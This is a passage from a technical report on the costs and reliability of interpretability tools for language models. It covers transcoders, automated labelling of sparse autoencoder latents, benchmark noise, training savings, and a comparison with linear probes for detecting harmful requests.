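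The graphs also explain more of the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt that reaches the output without passing through an error node. For one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, it was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with separate transcoders. Part of this advantage comes from the CLT's greater size, but the researchers report that CLTs did as well or better with equal training compute, because they need fewer latents. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the advantage on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with equal parameter counts, but noted that separate transcoders were not dramatically worse. A group with little memory might reasonably choose separate transcoders.

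Neither tool explains why the model attends to particular earlier tokens, which is sometimes the main question. The graphs take the attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct.

### Does a CLT show shortcuts that the model does not take?

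A CLT's latents can write to any later layer, which may also make the CLT misleading. Suppose a model infers Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas. A CLT could learn an early latent for "capital of the state containing Dallas" that writes "Austin" directly into a late layer. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the graph would leave out Texas and make a two-step inference look like a memorised fact. This is a serious error in safety work, where researchers often want to check the intermediate steps.

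Training can even favour such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues depends on the combined length of a latent's decoder vectors. Writing equally to 16 layers makes this length only 4 times as great as writing to one, whereas 16 separate latents would each incur their own penalty. Zhuo and colleagues' method fixes the number of active latents, so additional decoders carry no penalty.

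Their CLT averaged 10 active latents per layer, but it had 13.8 in the third layer, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last. Latents in earlier layers helped reconstruct the last layers' outputs. A CLT that took shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would features that really do persist through the model.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, and the CLT left this out. They reply that the CLT has to match the output of every layer on varied text, which should limit how far it departs from the model. They also use its graphs as hypotheses to test by experiment. Over 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first latent in the real model.

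That evidence is weaker for long chains. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the model and its CLT-based replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs were slightly less faithful, so using more compute to widen them may not help. Separate transcoders had broadly similar scores, which is evidence against treating them as a reliable standard for judging CLTs.

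Researchers can still use disagreements between a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and separate per-layer transcoders to choose which step to test in the model itself. For a model with 42 layers, training the separate transcoders with the same number of latents would add about 9 percent to the CLT's dense training compute. Gemma Scope 2 already provides both kinds of transcoder for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

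## What does it cost to label the latents and check them?

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many to label by hand, so developers mostly use language models to label them and pay by the token. They also pay to test whether the labels, and the SAE itself, are any good. Figures without a named source are this report's estimates.

### From firing patterns to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran the subject model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For one SAE on Gemma 2 9B, this costs less than a dollar on a rented H100. Latents that rarely fire need more text. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 30 percent fired 200 times or fewer, including 15 percent that never fired. Using text closer to the SAE's training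 data cut these shares to 15 and 1 percent.

Next, a second language model reads 40 passages on which the latent fired, each 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description. One latent fired on "return", "retreat", "circle back" and "regression", and the model described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. The description tends to be too narrow if the passages all come from the latent's strongest firings, and it can become too vague if they cover the full range of strengths.

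The last step tests the description on new passages, some of which make the latent fire. In detection, a language model reads the description and predicts which passages those are. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on them. Simulation is more demanding because the model has to predict how strongly the latent fires on every token. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

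Some latents fail these tests because their role is to affect what the subject model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of the input. Testing such a latent requires changing its value and generating text, which takes additional compute.

### What the tests cost

Simulation is the oldest of the three tests. Before SAEs were common, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They published labels for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, but only a little over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or higher. OpenAI called the procedure "quite compute intensive".

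The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates for testing 100,000 latents on 100 passages each.

| Test | Tokens read per latent | Tokens written per latent | Cost, Llama 70B | Cost, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

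The cheaper form of simulation needs the scoring model's probabilities for its prompt tokens, which providers of the leading closed models do not supply. Researchers using those models have to simulate token by token, which costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that the work has become about 150 times cheaper since OpenAI's method. That agrees with a July 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the newer pipeline, which estimates $1,300 for labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Part of the saving comes from using a cheaper model, since the same job with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $8,500. The $1,300 and $8,500 estimates also seem to include only five test passages per latent, because the post's token counts for five passages roughly reproduce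 the Claude figure.

### The price per latent

The cost of a label and its test is the number of tokens read and written, times the price of each:

cost per latent = (tokens read × price to read) + (tokens written × price to write)

The 40 passages contain 1,280 tokens. With instructions and firing strengths included, writing a label takes perhaps 2,000 tokens of input and 30 of output. Testing the label by detection on 100 passages takes another 17,000 tokens of input and 240 of output, more than eight times as many tokens as writing it.

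Suppose a developer runs an open model with 70 billion parameters on rented H100s. Reading a million tokens takes 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At 40 percent of peak speed and $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $0.30, close to the $0.34 implied by Paulo and colleagues' table. For a stronger commercial model, the estimates below assume $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, which matches the table's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices at the end of 2026 may differ.

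A specialised scorer can be much cheaper. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers and cannot write labels. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, so detection on 100 passages per latent costs $58 for 100,000 latents.

| Method | Per latent | 131,072 latents | 30 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, labels only | $0.0006 | $80 | $18,000 |
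| Open model for labels, Jev for detection | $0.0012 | $160 | $36,000 |
| Open model, labels and detection | $0.0058 | $760 | $170,000 |
| Strong model, labels only | $0.0065 | $850 | $190,000 |
| Strong model, labels and detection | $0.061 | $8,000 | $1.8 million |

Labelling and testing can therefore cost more than training. The compute for one SAE of this width on Gemma 2 9B costs about $400, including harvesting. Gemma Scope has 34 million latents at each sparsity level, and the compute for one level costs roughly $28,000, a sixth of the cost of labelling and testing 30 million latents with the open model. Training takes a larger share of the total when activations are longer, though, because the price of a label does not depend on the size of the subject model.

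Paulo and colleagues give a lower figure for writing labels, $200 per million latents. Since the passages alone contain 1,280 tokens per latent, that implies at most $0.16 per million tokens, less than half the price used in their own table. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a much higher actual bill with the same pipeline, about $50 for 540 latents, with $5 spent on labels and $45 on tests. This is nine cents per latent, more than the strong model's cost in the table, but the ratio of testing cost to labelling cost is close to the one estimated here.

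Writing labels may not require a strong model. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude's labels scored little better than Llama 3.1 70B's, and that both were similar to a person's. Caching could also reduce the cost, because 11,900 of the 17,000 tokens in the detection test are repeated text that a provider can process once and reuse.

Newer methods raise costs by using agents, which form a guess about a latent and run experiments to refine that guess. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared several such methods on 100 latents, but tested those based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on only 25 because of the expense.

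### Does a high score mean a good label?

In a test by Paulo and colleagues, people rated 81 labels. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with those ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Chen has since shown that a scorer can do well on fuzzing without reading the label. On Neuronpedia, the software that builds the test marks more tokens in the wrong examples than in the right ones, an average of 3.6 against 1.9 for one GPT-2 SAE. A rule that checks only whether an example has the number of marks used in the wrong ones reached an accuracy of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that did the actual scoring reached 0.838. They don't seem to have relied on this clue, because when Chen removed it and reran one of them, its score hardly changed. Still, a high fuzzing score on such data is weak evidence that the label is right.

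Scores also depend heavily on arbitrary choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the label and the wording of the label. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change.

Detection was the most stable test. It is also the cheapest, and its passages contain no marks to count. But when van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages, only 7 to 18 percent of the variation in detection scores reflected lasting differences between latents. The average over many latents is much steadier, so these tests are better suited to grading a whole SAE than to deciding whether to trust a particular label. A safety team that relies on a few latents would have to test them on many more passages.

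### Checking the SAE as a whole

The standard set of tests for an SAE is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). One of its eight tests grades labels on a random sample of 1,000 live latents. Chanin spent about $30 on this test for 20 evaluations, or about $1.50 each. The other seven need little or no paid labelling but need a GPU. The table gives the times that Karvonen and colleagues measured on an RTX 3090 for SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Several SAEs can share the set-up.

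| Test | What it measures | Minutes per SAE | Set-up minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | How well the model predicts text from rebuilt activations | 9 | 0 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether labels predict firing | 9 | 0 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents identify a known concept | 3 | 15 |
| Absorption | Whether a latent has gaps that more specific latents fill | 26 | 33 |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact and leaves related ones alone | 45 | 45 |
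| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge only | 10 | 33 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents cures a classifier of a false clue, such as gender | 6 | 22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one category's latents spares the others | 2 | 5 |
| Total | | 110 | 152 |

One evaluation is manageable, but developers need to run many. Karvonen and colleagues advise training each new design at several levels of sparsity, because many scores depend strongly on it. They also found that better reconstruction does not reliably improve results on the other tests, so developers cannot rely on the training loss alone.

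In Chanin's audit of SAEBench, training 16 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B took about 84 H100-hours, while evaluating them took 500 to 650, six to eight times as much. Evaluation took longer because Chanin tested each SAE at 11 or 28 points during training, 244 tests in all. Each test took 2 to 3 hours, less than most of the training runs, so a developer who tests only finished SAEs would use less GPU time for evaluation than for training.

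### How noisy are the benchmarks?

Chanin first ran the tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

before the difference is significant at the usual 95 percent level. The factor 2.78 allows for having estimated s from only five runs.

| Measure | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
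|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which wrongly suggested that an untrained SAE was better. Chanin also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so the true quality of each SAE was known. With 500 latents removed, the rank correlation between SCR and true quality was −0.64. Even with 10 removed, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing followed true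 quality fairly well. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP.

Automated interpretation needs real text, so the artificial data could not test it. On a real SAE, shuffling the decoder so that each latent wrote another latent's direction left the score unchanged at 0.790. The score depends only on when latents fire, so it does not measure whether they have the intended effect when a researcher uses them to change the model's behaviour. Randomised weights with the same sparsity still scored 0.694.

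The tests performed worst on similar SAEs, which are the kind developers mostly compare. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, the best variant was different for each random start.

### How noise leads to more training

Repeating a test reduces the noise from the test itself. If s is known well, the number of repeats needed for each SAE is about

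repeats = 7.7 × (s ÷ difference)²

so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. For automated interpretation, a difference of 0.002 would take about 31 repeats per SAE. At $1.50 each, that is still under $50.

Noise from the random start of training costs more to remove because each repeat requires training a new SAE. Suppose a developer compares two designs at one site of Gemma 2 9B. Training both once with a shared harvest costs about $500. Training each design at six sparsity levels, with three random starts per level, raises the number of SAEs from 2 to 36 and the cost to about $3,700, excluding evaluation.

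A developer who skips the repeats also risks training a whole suite with a design that won by luck. Replacing the suite later means training new latents and labelling them, at about $170,000 for 30 million latents with the open model.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which supplied the artificial data for the audit, offers a first filter that takes less compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider benchmarks on real language models too noisy to distinguish improvements in SAE design, and suggest trying new designs on artificial activations first. These activations are built as sums of feature directions, which is what SAEs assume. A design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds must still go through the more compute-intensive tests.

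## How much cheaper can training be made?

Many of the new designs that developers put through these tests aim at lower cost. A formula for a whole suite shows where savings can come from. If one harvest serves all S sites,

suite compute = 2NT + S × 12nMT

where N is the number of parameters in the subject model, T the number of tokens, n the activation length and M the width. Sparse code lowers the factor of 12. Routing lowers the number of latents that each activation has to pass through, layer grouping lowers the number of SAEs, and starting from a finished SAE shortens the training run. Sparse code, routing and grouping leave the cost of harvesting unchanged, while a shorter run also needs fewer harvested tokens. Figures without a named source are this report's estimates.

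### Skipping inactive latents

A dense training step has six matrix products of 2nM FLOPs each, although nearly all of the M latents are zero for any given token. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels that work only on the k active latents. The decoder then adds up k columns instead of M, and the gradients for the decoder, the encoder and the latents also involve only those k latents. The product for the offset is negligible in their code. Only the encoder's forward product stays dense, since the SAE has to compute every latent to find out which are the largest. The count per token becomes

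sparse training: 2nM + 8nk

dense ÷ sparse = 12M ÷ (2M + 8k)

With 131,072 latents and 100 active, the ratio is 5.98, just under Gao and colleagues' theoretical limit of 6. Using the stricter dense count of 10nM, the limit is 5. Gao and colleagues confirm that the encoder's forward product took up much of the remaining compute in practice. They also write that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scale, but that figure includes the speedup from splitting the SAE across chips. The kernels do not reduce quality, because the products they skip would all have been zero.

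For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the same reasoning gives a limit of 1.5 × (L + 3), where L is the number of layers, because most of the weights are in the decoders. Zhuo and colleagues found that running time falls much less.

Sparse kernels save a larger share of total compute when a developer trains more SAEs. For a single SAE of width 131,072 on Gemma 2 9B, harvesting takes most of the compute, so sparse kernels save about 20 percent of the total. With one such SAE at each of the 126 sites, they save about 81 percent.

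### Routing activations to small dictionaries

In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) reduce the one product that sparse kernels leave dense. A switch SAE divides its latents among E small SAEs, called experts. A router, which is a matrix with one row per expert, scores the experts for each activation and sends the activation to the best match. The output is the expert's reconstruction times the probability that the router gave to that expert, which lets the router learn along with the rest. An extra loss term discourages the router from overusing a few experts. Dense training of a switch SAE takes

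12nM ÷ E + 6nE

A Switch sparse autoencoder divides its M latents among N experts, and a router sends each token to one expert. FLOPs per token are proportional to 2M/N + N, where the second term is the router, compared with 2M for an undivided autoencoder. Mudide and colleagues treat the router as negligible and report up to 128 times fewer FLOPs with 24,576 latents and 128 experts, but their formula gives a 96-fold reduction. Adding experts beyond √(2M), or about 220 here, would increase the total.

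Most of the SAEs in the comparison were trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens. Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more latents. At equal width, they reconstructed the activations somewhat less well. The likely reason is that each activation reaches only one expert, so a feature that occurs in many kinds of text needs a latent in several. Between 5 and 10 percent of the latents in switch SAEs had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with none in the TopK SAEs.

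The loss of quality also depends on the site. The table compares SAEs of equal width, and the switch version has eight experts. "Performance kept" is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, on a scale where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0.

| Site | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, switch | Performance kept, TopK | Performance kept, switch |
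|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2, layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2, layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

Routing therefore suits the residual stream better than the other two sites, which make up two thirds of a suite like Gemma Scope. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) also attributes the weakness of switch SAEs to duplicated features. Its design sends each activation to two or more experts and keeps the strongest latents across them. This reduces the saving, since two experts take twice the compute of one.

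A developer can also use routing to get more latents for the same compute, but each additional latent needs a label. With eight experts of 131,072 latents each, labelling and testing with the open model priced earlier would cost about $6,100 instead of $760. Training and harvesting would still cost about $400 in compute. Mudide and colleagues counted FLOPs and did not measure running time. They expect the largest speedups on big clusters, where each expert can have its own GPU.

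### Training fewer SAEs

Because the residual stream is a running sum, it often changes little from one layer to the next. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, used this similarity to train one SAE for several neighbouring layers. They measured the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers, then merged the most similar layers into groups. They used the fewest groups for which the largest distance between layers within each group, averaged over the groups, stayed below a threshold. Each training activation came from a randomly chosen layer in the group, so a group SAE processed 1 billion activations, the same number as an SAE for a single layer.

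| Subject model | Layers | Groups | Separate SAEs (FLOPs) | Group SAEs (FLOPs) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 × 10¹⁸ | 0.77 × 10¹⁸ | 42.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 × 10¹⁸ | 2.21 × 10¹⁸ | 53.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 × 10¹⁸ | 5.77 × 10¹⁸ | 53.7% |

These totals include harvesting but may omit one SAE. Ghilardi and colleagues left the last layer out of the groups and say that it needs its own SAE. If the totals omit that SAE, the saving is slightly smaller than the table shows, falling to about 48 percent for the largest model.

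Grouping raised the share of variance left unexplained by about 0.015. A fairer comparison is with other uses of the same reduced compute, and grouping did well against those. For Pythia 1B, group SAEs left 0.182 of the variance unexplained and raised the model's prediction loss by 6.4 percent, compared with 0.188 and 8.1 percent for smaller SAEs trained on every layer with the same compute. Labels for the group SAEs scored about as well as labels for separate SAEs, though the test covered only 64 latents per SAE.

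Grouping also at least halves the number of latents to label in these models. However, the evidence comes only from the residual streams of three small models. Neighbouring layers may have less in common in their attention and MLP outputs, which, unlike the residual stream, are not running sums.

An even simpler way to save compute is to train SAEs on only some layers. Covering 4 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would cut SAE training compute by a factor of more than ten, and McDougall and colleagues trained their widest SAEs on only four layers of each model. The developer then cannot see what happens in the skipped layers, a limitation that matters most when tracing a computation step by step.

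### Starting from a finished SAE

Developers usually train a base model first and then tune it into a chat version, so a safety team may need SAEs for both. To adapt their base SAEs to chat data, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public collections and had the chat models write the responses, so that the SAEs would train on text those models actually produce. The paper does not report how many tokens this took, so how much compute the adaptation saved is unknown.

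Reusing the base model's SAE on the instruction-tuned model requires no extra training, and it often works. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both found this, except at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They trained one SAE on the base version and another on the instruction-tuned version, with identical settings, and inserted each into the tuned model. The two SAEs had nearly identical effects on the model's predictions at every layer tested except the deepest.

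Transfer can also fail throughout a model if tuning changed the weights unusually strongly, as it did in the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Tokens with abnormally large activations, such as the first token of a text, also cause errors. They make up less than 1 percent of tokens, but the errors spread to later ones. The base SAE may also reconstruct well on average but miss a feature that tuning created, if that feature affects only a few tokens. A safety team might care about such features, so some fine-tuning of the SAE on chat data seems worth the compute even where the base SAE reconstructs well.

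SAEs can even be transferred between models of different sizes. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map with an offset from one model's residual stream to another's and used it to convert the SAE's weights. Starting from the converted SAE, training for the larger model could take 50 percent less compute, though the developer still has to collect activations from that model.

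### Fine-tuning on the model's predictions

Ordinary training minimises the reconstruction error, but the size of that error doesn't reliably show how much it affects the subject model's predictions. End-to-end training adds a second term to the loss, the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions shift when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. This gives more faithful SAEs but takes much more compute, because each step needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the subject model, about four times the compute of a single forward pass. The text must also stay in order, and SAEs can no longer share a harvest of activations.

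For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen (2025) estimates in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that running the subject model takes up to 48 times as much compute. The estimate multiplies the fourfold increase by two, because the forward pass can no longer stop halfway, and by six, because the SAEs can no longer share a run of the model.

Karvonen used the combined loss only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, this took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it at three of four sparsity levels, but did worse at the sparsest level, with 20 active latents. The short fine-tune closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in prediction loss that ordinary training leaves between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted.

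The fine-tune saves compute relative to full end-to-end training, which few developers use. For a developer who trains SAEs in the ordinary way, it adds a little compute and improves predictions. On Gemma 2 9B, it would take up to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per SAE, or 4 percent of the compute for dense SAE training. With sparse kernels, which reduce the compute for the main run, the share would be about a quarter.

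Results on SAEBench were mixed. SAEs with the older ReLU design improved at sparse probing and at editing single facts, but got worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less, and less consistently. Chanin later found the spurious-correlation test unreliable, so the decline on it is weak evidence of harm. Better predictions should help most in tracing, by reducing the influence of error nodes. McDougall and colleagues applied the method to a few of their SAEs.

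### Building a readable model from the start

A developer could avoid separate SAEs by training a language model whose own units are easier to interpret. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) place a sparse layer in front of every MLP. It works like an SAE inside the model, and the MLP receives only what passes through it. An ordinary wide dictionary there would slow training of their 1.3-billion-parameter model by a factor of 3.2. Their design computes each latent's direction from its index number instead of storing it, and uses a hierarchy to search for active latents. This reduced the slowdown per token to a factor of 1.2.

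The model also needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same prediction loss that an ordinary transformer reached with 3 billion.

| Model | Extra tokens | Extra time per token | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7× | 1.22× | 8.2× |
| 200 million parameters, two levels | 9.4× | 1.47× | 13.8× |
| 200 million parameters, three levels | 9.4× | 2.06× | 19× |

Mack and colleagues report a penalty of 8 to 14 times at 1.3 billion parameters, but the figure of 14 matches their smaller model. They cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for models in which most weights are zero. The ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model had trained on only about two tokens per parameter, so the penalty for a fully trained model is unknown.

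For a model like Gemma 2 9B, an eightfold compute penalty would add about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to training, some 46 times the compute of the whole Gemma Scope SAE project. Unlike an SAE, the design guarantees that the latents include every feature an MLP uses. In tests on three known circuits, Mack and colleagues needed fewer edits to change the model's answer with the built-in latents than with SAEs. However, labels for the built-in latents scored lower than labels for SAE latents (0.80 against 0.86 for a TopK SAE), and the design doesn't cover attention.

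*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller penalty. Each MLP in the model consists of 768 tiny experts, 38 of which run for each token. Every expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its 768 entries, so experts cannot overwrite each other within a layer. With about the same compute per token, the model reached a loss of 2.417, slightly better than an ordinary dense transformer's 2.452. A standard mixture of experts reached a lower loss, 2.22, with 3 percent more compute.

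The second comparison matters more for developers who already use mixtures of experts. If loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, as Kaplan and colleagues estimated for language models, closing the gap in loss would take more than five times the compute. On a test of how specifically a description fits a single entry, the design scored 0.523, close to the 0.489 of an SAE trained on the dense model. But the design has only 768 entries per layer, far fewer than an SAE has latents, and an SAE trained on the new model scored 0.556.

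### Which savings multiply?

Sparse kernels, routing and grouping lower different factors in the formula, so their savings on SAE training multiply. One example is training an SAE of 131,072 latents on the residual stream at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, using 8 billion tokens. The table adds one saving at a time to this example, assuming that grouping halves the number of SAEs and that each SAE has eight experts. The last row adds activation replay, with a buffer of 260 million tokens.

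| Savings applied | SAE training (FLOPs) | Harvesting (FLOPs) | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1× |
| Sparse kernels | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 4.4× |
| Kernels, grouping | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 6.7× |
| Kernels, grouping, routing | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 12× |
| Kernels, grouping, routing, replay | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 83× |

The first three savings cut SAE training 96-fold, but they cut the total only 12-fold because harvesting activations then makes up most of it. At 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, the cost would fall from $4,300 to about $50.

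A real run would cost far more than $50 if it read its data from ordinary disks. In dense training, one H100 at that speed reads about 1 gigabyte of 32-bit activations per second. With kernels and eight experts, it would need to read 48 gigabytes per second. If the disks still supplied only 1 gigabyte per second, each SAE would take 32 hours however little arithmetic it needed, and the 21 group SAEs would cost about $2,000. Replay can help here too, because a large server can hold a buffer of 260 million activations in memory (1.9 terabytes at 16-bit precision).

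Other savings overlap. Grouping adds little for a developer who covers only four widely spaced layers, because none are close enough to share an SAE. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE and adding small correction layers to the model fix mostly the same errors, so using both is little better than using one. The end-to-end fine-tune also reduces the savings in the table, since for 21 SAEs it would take up to 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, more than everything in the last row. But starting a chat model's SAEs from the base model's combines well with kernels, grouping and routing, because it shortens the training run they apply to.

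The losses in quality may also add up. Grouping left about 0.015 more of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, routing 0.006 more in Gemma 2 2B, and replay up to 0.005 more in Llama-3.1 8B. These add up to about 0.026, which could be acceptable for many uses. But they come from separate experiments on different models, and the combined loss could be larger than the sum, because a group SAE has to fit the features of several layers into one dictionary, and routing would fill part of that dictionary with duplicates.

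## Do cheaper tools serve safety as well?

A probe takes less compute and storage than an SAE, however efficiently the SAE is trained. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, a probe has 3,584 weights and an offset, while an SAE with 131,072 latents has 940 million parameters. The SAE is worth the extra compute and storage only if it does something for safety that a probe cannot do, or does the same thing better. Figures without a named source are this report's estimates.

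### The price of a probe

In early 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind trained a probe to recognise users who want help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who described the work in a post that March, used 4,046 labelled examples. If each is 200 tokens long, running Gemma 2 9B on all of them takes

2 × 9.2 × 10⁹ × 4,046 × 200 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs

which is 38 seconds on an H100 at 40 percent of peak speed and costs three cents. Fitting the weights adds almost nothing, since even a thousand passes through the recorded activations take only about 10¹¹ FLOPs.

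Labelling accounts for most of the cost. Smith and colleagues drew largely on existing collections of harmful and harmless requests. A team starting from unlabelled text could have a language model label 4,046 examples for about $4 at the strong-model prices used earlier. Paying people to label them would cost about $1,000, at half a minute per example and $30 per hour.

Running the tools beside the model widens the gap. The table gives the added computation for each token that Gemma 2 9B processes.

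| Tool | FLOPs per token | Share of the model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 7,200 | 0.00004% |
| Encoder of one SAE, 131,072 latents | 9.4 × 10⁸ | 5% |
| Such encoders at all 42 layers | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 215% |

A team that already knows which latents it wants to watch can avoid most of this computation. With a JumpReLU SAE, computing 16 latents takes no more computation than running 16 probes, but a TopK SAE still has to compute all of its latents.

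### Which one classifies better?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers work better on SAE latents than on a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a small classifier to them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe.

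The comparison imitates a practitioner's choice of method. For each task, the researchers chose the standard method that did best on validation data and tested it on separate data. They then repeated the selection with the SAE classifiers added as candidates. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

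With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, SAE classifiers were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no gain there, because an SAE loses some of the activation's information. They hoped for an advantage in harder conditions, where a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the data. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half the labels. None of these conditions produced a meaningful average improvement.

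The SAE classifiers also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the researchers found no statistically significant improvement from newer designs.

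An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. When every classifier used only the last token of a text, the SAE won on 2.2 percent of tasks. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised that to 19.6 percent, but the standard methods still used only one token. When the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to weigh, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

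Smith and colleagues ran a test closer to a real safeguard. Their training data included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying with a harmful request. The test data came from other collections and included jailbreaks that were not in the training data, along with harmless requests that looked harmful. The linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on this new data. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data, where the team had expected SAEs to do especially well. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

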